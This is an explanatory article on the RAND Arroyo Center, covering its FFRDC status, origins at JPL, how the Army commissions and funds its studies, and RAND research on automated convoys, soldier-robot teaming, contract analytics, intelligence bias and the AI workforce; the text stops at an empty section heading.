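# The RAND Arroyo Center and its research on artificial intelligence and autonomy for the U.S. Army

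## What the Arroyo Center is and how the Army commissions a study from it

The Arroyo Center is a research organization that studies policy questions for the United States Army. It is part of the Army Research Division of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institution. According to RAND's *About Arroyo*, it dates from 1982 and is the Army's sole federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for studies and analysis. Its researchers write reports and brief senior officers. Most of their work covers the ordinary business of a large army, such as recruiting, health care, supply and strategy. Some of it covers artificial intelligence and autonomy, including studies of driverless trucks and units that combine soldiers with robots.

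RAND runs similar centers for the Air Force, the Office of the Secretary of War and the Department of Homeland Security, so a RAND report on military AI may not come from the Arroyo Center, and the Army may not have asked for it.

### What an FFRDC is

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is run by a private organization under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor. In exchange for unusual access to the sponsor's information, the center accepts unusual limits on how it may use that information. This arrangement, rather than federal funding, distinguishes an FFRDC from ordinary contractors, many of which also depend on federal money.

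The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the government's purchasing rules, sets the terms. An FFRDC has to meet a special long-term need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. To do that, it has access to the agency's employees and facilities, and it may see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, that it could not see under a normal contract. In return it must act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It is not supposed to use its privileged position to compete with private firms, and it may do work for other clients only when the private sector does not otherwise offer it.

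Suppose the Army wants to compare robotic vehicles from two manufacturers. An analyst at an FFRDC could look at confidential cost and test data from both, which neither manufacturer would accept if the analyst's employer also sold vehicles. So the objectivity in the rule comes mainly from having nothing to sell, since the same rule encourages a long and close relationship with the sponsor. People disagree about whether that makes an FFRDC independent enough.

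The arrangement is not permanent. A written agreement sets out the relationship and how long it may last, as SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-1—Sponsoring agreements* explains. Before extending it, the agency must carry out a comprehensive review of whether it still needs the center, and the head of the agency has the final decision, according to SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-4—Reviewing FFRDC’s*. The Army renewed its contract for the Arroyo Center in 2021. (Anyone looking up these rules may meet two sets of numbers. In the overhauled text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2025), they sit in subpart 35.4 under much the same headings.)

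The Army's regulation defines the Arroyo Center as a division of RAND. In its 2021 annual report on the center, RAND described FFRDCs in general as "government-owned, contractor-operated". This common description fits some federal laboratories but is misleading for the Arroyo Center.

### From Caltech to RAND

The Arroyo Center started outside RAND. On April 1, 1982, the Army signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech operates for NASA. JPL's *Memorandum of Understanding Between Caltech & the U.S. Army Established* (1982) listed autonomous systems first among its research areas and forecast work for about 300 engineers and scientists. The agreement covered prototypes and technical research rather than advice to generals.

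A month later, in May 1982, the Army approached JPL about creating an analysis center modeled on RAND and its relationship with the Air Force, which dated to 1946. JPL first ran the effort as the Army Analysis Program and renamed it the Arroyo Center in May 1983, so the usual founding date of 1982 is that of the earlier program. The fullest short account is SNAC's *Jet Propulsion Laboratory (U.S.). Arroyo Center*, a catalogue entry based on the laboratory's archives.

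The program went badly almost from the start. In October 1982, JPL set up a committee to work out its charter, chaired by William Pickering, a former director of the laboratory. His January 1983 report presented his own opinions, which the other members had not discussed, and three of them dissociated themselves from it. JPL went ahead and chose Richard Montgomery as the center's first director in September 1983. Montgomery came from a defense research company and, as JPL's *Dr. Richard A. Montgomery Appointed Director of the Arroyo Center* (1983) noted, had chaired the Army Science Board, the Army's panel of scientific advisers, until taking the job.

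At meetings in November and December 1983, Caltech professors objected to the amount of classified work, to the risk that military research at an off-site center posed to Caltech's reputation, and to how little the faculty and administrators oversaw the center. Caltech's president, Marvin Goldberger, admitted that he had not kept them properly informed. In January 1984 the faculty voted for Caltech to give up the center. That September the Army's Chief of Staff decided to transfer it to RAND, whose arrangement with the Air Force the Army had originally set out to copy. JPL closed its own operation at the end of January 1985.

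### How a question becomes a study

The U.S. Army's *AR 5-21 RAND Arroyo Center* (2018), the regulation that governs the center, sets out the steps for commissioning a study, each of which gives someone a chance to shape the result. The 2018 edition is essentially a 2012 text with administrative updates, and some of its job titles have since changed.

Any Army organization or RAND's own managers may propose a project. For example, the general responsible for Army logistics might want to know how many soldiers a convoy of partly driverless trucks would need. The center may also spend up to 25 percent of its annual budget on exploratory and supporting work, so some questions come from the researchers themselves.

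Every project past the exploratory stage needs a sponsor, who must be a general officer or a civilian of equivalent rank. The sponsor and RAND agree on a written summary of the methods, expected benefits, milestones and amount of researchers' time. The sponsor also appoints an action officer to deal with RAND day to day. Before approval, RAND checks the proposal with the Army's study management office to avoid duplicating other work, but a second study of the same subject is allowed if the sponsor wants an independent look.

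The Army probably has the most influence at this step, because the official who will receive the answer helps write the question. If the question is how best to use robotic trucks, the study will not address whether to buy them.

The Army approves the center's studies, mostly through the Arroyo Center Policy Committee, the board of senior Army leaders that guides the center. The committee meets at least twice a year, reviews the annual research plan and approves individual projects. The regulation names the Vice Chief of Staff and the Army's acquisition chief as co-chairs, but by the time of the 2021 annual report the Under Secretary of the Army had replaced the acquisition chief. RAND's page on its Army Research Division lists 27 committee seats, which cover nearly every major headquarters office and command. The list is partly out of date because it still includes Army Futures Command,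 whose functions the Army merged into a new command in 2025.

The committee approves *core agenda* projects as part of the annual plan, and Army headquarters pays for them from a central budget. *Add-on projects* come from Army commands and offices that want something outside that plan and pay for it themselves. Under the regulation, an add-on needs the approval of only one official, the committee's "lead agent", so a command with money to spend can get a study without first persuading two dozen other senior leaders that the question matters. RAND, however, describes the committee as vetting add-ons too. Both kinds of project go through a single contract between the Army and RAND.

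The center draws its researchers from RAND's general research staff, which numbered nearly 700 when the Army described it in 2019. Army organizations must give the researchers prompt access to relevant documents, data and briefings, subject to security rules, and the sponsor vouches that they are authorized to receive it. The sponsor also holds initial, interim and final reviews with the team. Some Army majors and lieutenant colonels spend a year at the center as fellows, bringing knowledge of current doctrine to its projects. They then serve on a senior staff for three years, which gives the Army staff officers who are familiar with RAND.

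When RAND asks to publish a report, the sponsor has 30 calendar days to confirm its classification and factual accuracy. The sponsor may block public release only if the report contains uncorrected factual errors or classified, proprietary or sensitive information, not because it criticizes the Army or disagrees with its leadership. This is a strong protection as written, but it is weakened because the regulation's glossary does not define "sensitive".

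According to RAND's 2021 annual report, the sponsor's responsibilities include "utilizing project findings, and implementing recommendations." The regulation requires less of sponsors. They must evaluate a project within 90 days of its completion, but their listed duties don't include carrying out recommendations. The regulation's checklist for internal controls has four questions, about the annual program, the committee's review, the project descriptions and the filing of evaluations, and none concerns whether anybody acted on a study. The regulation therefore has no procedure for finding out whether a study changed anything, although it does have one for finding out whether the sponsor was satisfied.

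### Who oversees the center from day to day

The lead agent manages the research program because the committee is too senior and meets too rarely to do so. This official evaluates the program each year, oversees its budget and contract, and makes sure each project has a sponsor.

Day-to-day oversight of the Arroyo Center seems to have moved to another office and then back. The regulation assigns it to the Director of Program Analysis and Evaluation, who works for the Army's resource planning chief (the Deputy Chief of Staff, G-8). The 2021 annual report instead named the Director of the Center for Army Analysis, who was then Steven Stoddard. More recently, RAND's page on its federally funded centers has listed the Director of Program Analysis and Evaluation as the Arroyo Center's sponsor, meaning the office responsible for the whole center rather than for a single study.

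### The budget, and why it is hard to read

The center has its own line in the Army's research budget, program element 0605103A. The U.S. Army's *Rand Arroyo Center* (2019), an official budget exhibit, gives the fiscal 2018 figure. The official sources for later years are the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the same annual table under the department's old and new names. HigherGov's *Rand Arroyo Center*, a page on a commercial site that tracks the defense budget, covers the years between the exhibit and those tables.

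| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19.3 | Actual | U.S. Army |
| 2020 | 12.6 | Actual | HigherGov |
| 2021 | 13.0 | Actual | HigherGov |
| 2022 | 31.1 | Actual | HigherGov |
| 2023 | 30.8 | Actual | HigherGov |
| 2024 | 35.3 | Actual | Department of Defense |
| 2025 | 38.1 | Requested and enacted | Department of Defense |
| 2025 | 31.1 | Actual | Department of War |
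| 2026 | 10.9 | Requested and enacted | Department of War |
| 2027 | 10.7 | Requested | Department of War |

The drop in 2020 was an actual cut to the core agenda, according to the Army. It had planned to request $19.9 million but requested $13.1 million, citing Army modernization priorities and a lower projected need for RAND's studies.

The line more than doubled in 2022, rising by $18 million. It had never covered all of the Army's spending at the center, because the commands paid for add-on projects out of their own budgets. HigherGov reported in its summary of the 2025 request that the Policy Committee had directed changes to "consolidate resources" and adjust the center's business model. This probably means that money which had reached RAND through separate Army budgets now went through the central line. If so, much of the increase paid for research that the Army was already buying.

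It is unclear how much of the increase was transferred money, because none of these budget documents separates it from new money. The pattern looks more like a transfer than growth, because the budget rose abruptly and then stayed nearly flat for a year. The later rise to $35.3 million in 2024 may well be real growth, though modest.

The same caution applies to the fall in 2026. The enacted amount is 71 percent below the one for 2025, and the earlier budget plan had forecast about $39 million for the year. The R-1 tables don't explain the drop. The new level is close to that of 2020 and 2021, which is consistent with the Army having gone back to paying for many studies as add-ons, but also with a deep cut. Sponsors have to log add-on projects in an Army database, and totals from there would show which explanation is right.

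Either way, the sums are small. The 2026 amount is about 0.06 percent of the Army's $18.3 billion research and development budget, and it has to cover every subject in the core agenda. In fiscal 2019, when the budget line was $19.8 million, the Army planned $5.7 million for the program on forces and logistics, whose work includes assessing new technology. Studies of AI and autonomy had to share that money with work on supply chains, vehicle fleets and communications networks.

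## Studies of driverless convoys and of soldiers working with machines

Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan made supply trucks dangerous to drive, and the Army began looking for ways to move cargo with fewer people in the cabs. According to Breaking Defense, it set up a trial called Expedient Leader Follower in 2017 to test whether trucks with robotic driving kits could carry supplies around a battlefield.

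*Automating Army Convoys*, by McKay (2020) and eight colleagues at RAND, examines which kinds of automated convoy the Army could use within one to five years and what could go wrong with them, the practical question behind that trial. RAND's press release for the study, *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), credits the work to the Arroyo Center's Forces and Logistics program but does not name the Army official who sponsored the study.

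### Three kinds of automated convoy

McKay's team compared the Army's existing practice with three ways of using automated trucks in the field, called employment concepts. For each concept, the team estimated how many soldiers it would take out of danger and examined its technical risks, such as whether the truck can handle the road, and its tactical risks, such as what happens if the truck stops in an ambush.

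In a *fully autonomous* convoy, nobody rides in the vehicles. In a *partially unmanned* convoy, soldiers drive the lead truck and unoccupied trucks follow its path. A *minimally manned* convoy also has a crewed lead truck, but one soldier sits in the driver's seat of each following truck, watches the road and the automated system, and takes the wheel when the system can't handle a situation.

| Concept | Who rides in the following trucks | Fewer soldiers at risk | Readiness, as judged in 2020 |
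|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | One soldier each | 28% | Ready for cities and highways |
| Partially unmanned | Nobody | 37% | Several years away, even on highways |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody, and nobody in the lead truck | 78% | The technology did not exist |

*Autonomous Convoys* (Perry, 2021), a Canadian officer's paper that draws on the RAND report, adds detail on how these convoys would work on the road. Operators at a control station would monitor a fully autonomous convoy and steer a truck remotely if it met something its software could not handle. In a partially unmanned convoy, if an empty truck lost the path, a spare driver would have to get out of an accompanying armored vehicle, walk to the truck and drive it until it could follow again. One advantage of having a driver already in the truck is that no one has to walk to it.

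RAND's two accounts of the study differ on timing. According to the report's summary, the partially unmanned concept would be ready for highways in 2019 "at the earliest", but in the February 2020 press release McKay said it was still several years off. Most likely the team finished its analysis well before publication and the technology was not ready by the earliest date.

### What the percentages count

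For every 100 soldiers in an ordinary convoy, a minimally manned convoy would have 72, a partially unmanned one 63 and a fully autonomous one 22. The Army could therefore keep a driver in each following truck and still get about three-quarters of the reduction in soldiers that it would get by leaving those trucks empty, which is probably the best argument for the minimally manned concept.

The press release gives the percentages but not the size or makeup of the convoy, which matter a great deal. For example, *The Future is now at JRTC*, a U.S. Army article about leader-follower technology, describes a goal of having three soldiers in one protected vehicle lead nine driverless cargo trucks. These are palletized load system trucks, heavy vehicles that normally carry two soldiers each, as McKay told Choi in *Automating Army Convoys*, a trade article with the same title as the study.

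With ordinary crews, that convoy needs 21 soldiers: 3 in the lead vehicle and 18 in the trucks. It needs 12 with one driver per truck, a cut of 43 percent, and 3 with no one in the trucks, a cut of 86 percent. Both cuts are larger than RAND's figures of 28 and 37 percent.

RAND's convoy must therefore have included many soldiers whom automation would not replace. If the minimally manned concept removes one of the two soldiers in each following truck, its cut of 28 soldiers in 100 implies roughly 28 following trucks with 56 soldiers in them. Emptying those trucks should remove all 56, but the partially unmanned concept removed only 37. The other 19 must still be in the convoy, perhaps as the spare drivers whom Perry describes or as crews of additional lead trucks. The 22 who remain even in a fully autonomous convoy may be escorts. The Army's simpler convoy of ten vehicles has no escorts or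 spare drivers, so quoting its 86 percent as the benefit of driverless trucks assumes that nothing breaks down and nobody attacks.

The percentages also count soldiers exposed to danger, not casualties. If each soldier faced the same risk in either kind of convoy, the partially unmanned one, with 63 soldiers, would suffer about an eighth fewer casualties than the minimally manned one, with 72. It would lose that advantage if stalled trucks raised the risk to each of its soldiers by more than 14 percent. On the other hand, Perry points out that the drivers in a minimally manned convoy spend the whole trip in largely unarmored trucks, while the spare drivers in a partially unmanned one ride behind armor. The number of soldiers exposed doesn't show whether the armor or the stalled trucks would affect casualties more.

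### Why McKay's team wanted to keep a driver

McKay's team recommended the minimally manned concept as a "bridging" strategy until the Army could safely remove the drivers from the following trucks. Their main worry was that if one truck stopped at an obstacle its software couldn't handle, the trucks behind it might stop too, making the convoy an easy target. A driver in the cab could steer around the obstacle and keep the convoy moving. Soldiers using the system every day would also give the Army years of feedback for improving the driverless version.

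McKay's team were fairly open about the recommendation's drawbacks. A single driver loses the companion who used to share the work. Soldiers in the convoy might have more to think about, even though the truck does much of the driving, because many of the tasks that change involve sensing and making decisions. In a partially unmanned convoy, the crew of the lead vehicle might also have to manage the driverless trucks behind it.

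For this reason the team treated the design of the cab as the main technical weakness of the minimally manned concept. A driver who gets a late or confusing warning is a poor safeguard. The team singled out three features: how the truck shows its driver what its sensors perceive, how it warns the driver through more than one sense (with sound and vibration, for example), and how it communicates with the outside.

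The researchers also expected automation to change whom the Army recruits, since convoys would need more senior drivers and fewer beginners. But the Army can't easily hire experienced military drivers from outside. It trains beginners to become senior drivers, so cutting too many junior posts would eventually leave it short of them.

### The risks, and how much of them remains

McKay stressed that automated driving in 2020 had little to do with war. Companies had tested it mainly on well-kept roads with standard signs and markings, while an Army convoy might cross open country, pass herds of animals and come under fire. According to the report's summary, fully unmanned trucks might not be able to handle rough terrain or an enemy attack for many years.

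An enemy can disrupt a convoy without shooting at it. In the most common leader-follower design that Perry describes, the lead vehicle records its route as a series of GPS points, and the following trucks use radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to keep their spacing and avoid obstacles. If an enemy jams GPS, the followers can't track the route and will probably stop until a driver takes over. The radar and lidar also give off signals that make the convoy easier to find. Each follower can instead track the vehicle ahead with a camera, which needs no GPS and gives off no such signals, but dust, smoke or a bumpy road can stop this from working, so a driver in the cab is useful with either design.

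Perry adds that a truck in city traffic should stop when something blocks the road, but a truck in an ambush may have to push through. The software would have to learn to tell these situations apart, and there is little recorded driving in ambushes for it to learn from.

McKay's team also named cyberattack as a risk, which they thought the Army could reduce by writing clear technical requirements early in development. Finally, they warned that pressure to take soldiers out of danger might build before the trucks were ready, and they advised the Army to prepare accurate assessments of the trucks' readiness in advance. The bridging strategy could conceivably add to that pressure, because once a truck has driven itself for months with a soldier sitting idle in the cab, it becomes harder to explain why the soldier has to be there.

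These judgments concern the technology of 2020 or slightly earlier, and some are now out of date. Autonomous off-road driving has improved considerably. The Army Research Laboratory describes vehicles that navigate difficult natural terrain by themselves at speeds useful in operations, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *How the US Army is Advancing Research in Robotics, AI and Autonomy*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an uncrewed Ripsaw M5, a tracked vehicle, cleared mines autonomously in a demonstration. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes soldiers at Fort Bragg trying out autonomous trucks, mine detection and robots for breaching obstacles, all on the same problem, in August 2026.

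The technology for dealing with an enemy is less advanced. In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that could breach minefields under fire, with autonomous control beyond the operator's line of sight, and it plans to assess them in early 2027. Demonstrations like this can show that a vehicle is capable of a task, but they provide little evidence of how often it gets stuck and needs a person to rescue it, which was crucial for McKay's team.

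The Army's aims for supply trucks are also still modest. OEM Off-Highway's *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*, an article on the prototypes that the Army was testing in 2025, reports that officials wanted reliable followers, as in the partially unmanned concept, rather than trucks that operate entirely on their own. By then the Army had wound down its own work on driving kits in favor of commercial ones. Oliverio's list of the autonomous systems that the Army wants to buy and field by fiscal 2028 includes resupply by boat but does not mention trucks. Read as a forecast for today, the 2020 study was too cautious about terrain, but its view that driverless convoys would arrive in stages has held up.

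### One Team, One Fight

Soldiers who fight beside machines, or plan operations with them, depend on them in more complicated ways than the driver of a truck that follows another truck, who mostly needs to know when to intervene. Wong, Hou and colleagues investigated the difficulties the Army might face when it pairs soldiers with AI for specific combat tasks in *One Team, One Fight*, a RAND report from July 2025.

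They argue that the Army can't simply transfer the abilities AI has shown in civilian life, such as driving through complicated city traffic and writing humanlike text, to military units. Their reason is that units depend on cohesion, the close familiarity that lets a group act together under stress. In the best small units, soldiers can recognize one another in the dark by outline and walk, and the best headquarters staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time. They think civilian experience can help with bringing machines into such groups but needs a lot of adapting.

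Soldiers might find it hard to work with machines. They get to know a comrade's habits over months of training, but a software update can change how a machine behaves overnight. A planning assistant new to a particular general may produce a competent plan that the general would never use.

The argument applies to software in a headquarters as much as to robots in the field, so its subject is much broader than the convoy study's. According to RAND's catalogue page for *One Team, One Fight*, the report's recommendations are meant to help the Army create AI systems that integrate well with the soldiers who have to use them. This gives the systems' designers some of the burden, which a training program alone would leave to the soldiers.

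This report most likely came from the Arroyo Center, but its catalogue page does not name a RAND unit. Its subject is the Army, and its lead author, Jonathan Wong, has been associate director of the center's Strategy, Doctrine, and Resources Program, according to a Pacific Council biography. However, RAND's researchers can work for more than one of its centers. The report's subtitle calls it "Volume I", but neither the catalogue page nor the distributor's listing mentions a second volume.

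### Letting machines make first contact

By the time the report came out, the Army had been experimenting with mixed units for almost two years. Army Futures Command, then in charge of modernization, began its human-machine integration effort in 2023. *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025) traces the effort to the goal of "no blood for first contact", set by Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army.

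First contact is the moment when a force meets the enemy, often by driving into a minefield or an ambush. The command's leader, General James Rainey, wanted machines to find the danger first. He argued that troops crossing a river should not have to locate the enemy by sending soldiers out on the bridge. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) quotes him as saying that the Army would never hand soldiers' ethical decisions in combat to a robot.

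Futures Command wrote the requirements, the Rapid Capabilities and Critical Technologies Office brought the equipment together, and the Combined Arms Center worked out doctrine, supply and training. Nobody was sure yet what a mixed unit would look like. Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, Rainey's deputy, wondered whether robots should help soldiers into a good position or soldiers should help robots into one, as they do with working dogs. He thought it might be both.

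The Army's first attempt was a platoon of 18 infantry soldiers that it began forming at Fort Moore, Georgia, in September 2023. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes it in detail. An air section of five soldiers flew scout drones and armed drones, a ground section of nine operated robot dogs and three armed robotic vehicles, and the remaining four soldiers ran the platoon. The soldiers trained with the equipment, practiced against an opposing force that was free to fight as it liked, and then joined larger units for exercises at the National Training Center in California in March 2024.

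Young and Winstead report that the air section's drones destroyed entire enemy platoons and armored vehicles in exercises before any soldier fired a shot. The ground robots drew fire away from soldiers, but they needed to be tougher and have better power supplies, and their operators could not control them over long distances without a drone to relay the signal. Radios, drones and robots could also jam one another unless someone planned their frequencies. Because the article is the Army's account of its own experiment, the problems it reports are more credible than its praise.

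Dooley and Miles describe the Army's ambition to have one soldier control many robots. In the experimental platoon, however, each armed ground robot needed two soldiers, one to operate it and one to command it and fire its gun. This arrangement can still be worthwhile if both soldiers are well behind the front, but it does not reduce the number of soldiers needed.

In the most interesting failure, soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire before the ground robots could meet the enemy, so the robots did not absorb the first contact. Young and Winstead treat this as a problem of timing between the robots and the troops behind them. It could also be a matter of trust, since holding fire while a machine goes ahead means relying on the machine. Or perhaps the soldiers were doing what years of infantry training had taught them. Even a robot that worked perfectly would not have fixed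 the problem, which shows why Wong and colleagues' subject deserves study.

Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports a survey of senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which found that they do not automatically trust AI, contrary to a common assumption in military planning. Commanders who trust AI too little may take so long to approve a target that they lose the speed it was supposed to provide. The survey covers future generals and admirals, however, and a private who walks behind an armed robot may view AI differently.

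A soldier who trusts a faulty robot is in more danger than one who doesn't, so more trust is not always better. The Army Research Laboratory's Human Autonomy Teaming program is building tools that let soldiers find out when and why a machine has behaved unexpectedly, and then correct its behavior, partly by teaching it themselves. The tools give soldiers a reason to trust the machine in some situations and not in others.

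Soldiers also have to do more than learn the controls. Members of the experimental platoon became proficient with all their equipment in a week and mastered it, including troubleshooting, in about two, with help from the manufacturers' representatives early on. By October 2026 the Army had a specialty of "robotics technicians", and the Special Forces' training chief argued that autonomy on the battlefield requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. The headline of Tucker (2026) is *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, and a two-week course is unlikely to teach soldiers to keep adapting.

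## AI for Army data, intelligence and staffing, and RAND's work on ethics

Many of the Army's likely uses for AI are in offices. Army Contracting Command awarded almost 170,000 contracts worth $56.4 billion in fiscal 2016, but its data scientists could not study them properly because they lacked common software and their computers could not read most of the files. The command's parent organization, Army Materiel Command, sponsored an Arroyo Center project to get around these problems. *Army Analytic Capabilities*, a short 2021 report by Marcellino, Grana and colleagues, describes what they built and argues that the Army could start saving money at once.

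### Making old contracts searchable

Most of the command's contract files were unsearchable scanned pages stored in a proprietary archive format. The team extracted nine years of files, about 500,000 contracts, and indexed them with Apache Solr, a free search program. It then used optical character recognition to turn the images into text. Analysts could now search the contracts using ordinary words. For example, someone who searched for "cut" and "grass" would see from the results that "groundskeeping" was another useful term.

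The team did this on rented cloud computers because the command's own system was too slow and unstable to search all of its data. Replacing that system would have required a large upfront investment, whereas cloud companies charge for the storage and computing a customer uses.

The command's security rules also kept its data scientists from installing common analysis tools or working on remote computers. Marcellino and colleagues accepted that the Army has to protect its networks, but they wanted the command to work with the G-6, the staff office for communications and networks, to get analysts wider permissions. This is probably their cheapest suggestion, and without those permissions the command's own staff could not have used what the team had built.

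### Predicting which contracts will have money left over

The team also built a machine-learning model to show what better analysis could do. When the Army signs a contract, it sets aside money to pay for it. The part it has not yet paid out is an *unliquidated obligation*. The Army can no longer use any that remains when its fund is canceled.

The model predicted which contracts would end this way. The team used data on 300,000 contracts from fiscal 2012 to 2014, with about 150 facts on each, such as its length, its value and the office that signed it. The model was a random forest, a fairly simple method that builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their predictions.

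Marcellino and colleagues report that 88 percent of the model's predictions were correct, but a model that always predicted "nothing left over" would have been right 78 percent of the time. That baseline comes from their table of purchase types, which covers about 137,000 contracts and implies that 22 percent had something left over, though the team put the share at about 25 percent.

The team gave two other, more informative scores in a footnote. The model's precision was 68 percent, meaning about two-thirds of the contracts it flagged did have money left over. Its recall was 82 percent, meaning it found about four-fifths of all such contracts. Out of 1,000 contracts, about 220 would have money left over. The model would flag about 180 of these and miss 40, and it would wrongly flag about 85 others. The model is good enough to tell an official which contracts to check, but not to take money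 away from contracts automatically.

The team estimated that the Army might reallocate around $1 billion. They did not explain the calculation in the published report, and RAND has not published the longer technical version. They also called the sum an "immediate" opportunity, which seems too strong. The government generally cancels funds five years after the period for signing new contracts with them ends, so much of the money from 2012 to 2014 must already have been gone when the team finished its research in July 2020. The estimate is better understood as a rough guide to what the Army might save on similar future contracts.

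To save the money, officials would need a warning while they could still spend it on something else. An early warning might be less accurate than the pilot, because two of the model's important predictors, the contract's current value and its duration up to the completion date, can change after the contract is signed.

The report's text also wrongly identifies equipment as the type of purchase with the most contracts that have money left over, which could send officials to the wrong contracts. Equipment has the most contracts overall, but multiplying the columns of the team's table shows that few of them have money left over.

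| Type of purchase | Contracts | Share with money left over | Implied number with money left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory and assistance services | 29,587 | 42.8% | 12,700 |
| Operation and maintenance of equipment | 13,931 | 37.7% | 5,300 |
| Research and development | 12,053 | 26.9% | 3,200 |
| Equipment | 30,246 | 9.7% | 2,900 |
| Supplies and materials | 20,471 | 11.1% | 2,300 |

Advisory services account for more than four times as many of these contracts as equipment. The text makes the same mistake about Army organizations, giving the largest number to Research, Development and Engineering Command when the figures imply about 4,900 there and 5,300 at Aviation and Missile Command.

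### Why the team advised the Army not to wait

Marcellino and colleagues thought that the Army could start analyzing its data with what it had, instead of waiting for a complete new system to hold the data, as large organizations often do. A project team could copy a batch of data to the cloud once, show that the analysis was worthwhile, and only then pay for scheduled updates and eventually automatic ones. The software was already on the market, and much of it was free.

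The pilot supports this advice in a way the team did not emphasize. The model used the Army's accounting system and a federal procurement database, both already machine-readable, and did not need the 500,000 scanned contracts. The Army could therefore have looked for leftover money without converting any documents, so the $1 billion is not evidence that converting them is worth the cost. The search tool may well be worth having, but the team did not estimate its savings.

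Starting many small projects risks creating more isolated databases. The team recommended several more pilots in other commands, along with an Army policy on open-source software and cloud storage to keep the pilots compatible. It also suggested that the Army give itself perhaps a year to provide a shared place to analyze all its key business data.

### Bias in intelligence preparation of the battlefield

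A contracting model can learn from hundreds of thousands of finished contracts, but intelligence analysts have far less data for predicting what an enemy will do.

The Army's procedure for this is *intelligence preparation of the battlefield*, which newer documents call intelligence preparation of the operational environment. In four steps, the staff defines the area that matters to the operation, works out how terrain, weather and civilians will affect both sides, studies how the enemy is organized and usually fights, and predicts what the enemy might do. To help a commander plan a river crossing, for instance, analysts would work out where vehicles could cross after heavy rain, which enemy units were near those places, and whether those units were more likely to defend the bank or wait and counterattack.

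Bias can enter at any step, but the last two are the most vulnerable to it because they depend on an analyst's idea of the enemy. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* explains how mental models lead analysts to see a problem through their own experience and overlook ideas that don't fit. It cites a 2018 Army War College report that found a bias toward familiar, Soviet-style hierarchies. An analyst with this bias might look for a headquarters to attack when the enemy is a loose network without one.

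RAND published a study in 2024 on whether AI could reduce human bias in this procedure. As with *One Team, One Fight*, the study's Army subject alone doesn't show that it came from the Arroyo Center.

In principle, software could help by calculating how rain affects every road in an area, comparing a new report with thousands of old ones, and listing enemy options that the staff has not considered. It is much less likely to correct a wrong idea of the enemy if its training material contains the same idea. For example, a model trained on decades of exercises against a Soviet-style opponent would probably predict that kind of opponent.

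More data would not easily solve this, because there is little data about real combat. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, gives this scarcity as one reason traditional intelligence methods, which draw on a richer understanding of context, can be more valuable. It also warns that large language models can present false information confidently and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. For example, a well-written paragraph predicting an attack from the north may be very persuasive to an officer who already expects one.

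The Army's Command and General Staff College has tested AI on this kind of work. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two who used AI agents, including one for intelligence preparation. This design can show whether two people with AI can finish on time the work that normally takes 14 people. It's poorly suited to measuring bias, because the teams differed in size and membership as well as in their tools, and because a fluent analysis can still be biased. A better test would give several staffs, some with AI and some without, the same evidence about an enemy who behaves unexpectedly, and count how many staffs notice the unexpected behavior.

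There is better evidence about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, with demographically similar members of the public. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken chatbot. The academy had made humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25, and Defense One suggested that this and similar efforts had worked, though West Point is selective and its cadets might have done better than the public anyway. The result still suggests that officers need not be as easily misled as the public.

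### The AI and data workforce

Of the Arroyo Center studies covered here, the contracting study offers the most concrete evidence about the Army's data workforce, although its purpose was to save money. It concerns data scientists whom the Army had already hired but kept from using ordinary tools. Hiring more of them would not have helped much until they could use those tools. The study did not count the Army's data scientists or estimate how many it needs.

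*Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, a 2025 RAND study by Crosby, Thompson and colleagues, examined how AI could help manage the department's more than 770,000 civilian employees. It did not cover uniformed personnel. The study came from the National Defense Research Institute (NDRI), RAND's center for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and other defense bodies, rather than from the Arroyo Center.

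Crosby and colleagues reviewed published research and interviewed six people from the government's central personnel office, the Defense Department's civilian personnel service and the Department of the Air Force. None represented the Army. The team found some early uses for AI promising, such as drafting job descriptions that meet federal rules and helping applicants find suitable jobs. But the department's personnel data needed a lot of cleaning first, and its separate systems did not work well together. One official wanted to standardize the hiring process before judging whether AI tools helped.

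This advice is more cautious than that of Marcellino and colleagues, which makes sense because wrongly rejecting a job applicant may break employment law, whereas wrongly flagging a contract wastes some of an official's time. Crosby and colleagues also acknowledged that their six interviews, some with people suggested by earlier interviewees, might not represent the range of views. Their report is a reasonable list of ideas to test, and they did not intend it as a definitive plan.

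More recent RAND work deals with what military staff need to know. Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (August 2026) covered a RAND report that recommended short, timely courses in AI, data and cyber operations for officers and warrant officers well beyond the technical specialties. The report was about the Air Force and Space Force, so the Army would need its own evidence about which jobs to start with.

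Some of that evidence comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank outside RAND. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, its paper on 131 officer specialties, finds that existing AI tools affect every one. In the most affected specialties, the tools could heavily affect as much as 64 percent of the daily workload, though an officer may still need to do those tasks. If AI reaches every specialty, the Army's new AI career field can train only a small part of the people who will use it.

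### How the sponsor shapes the question

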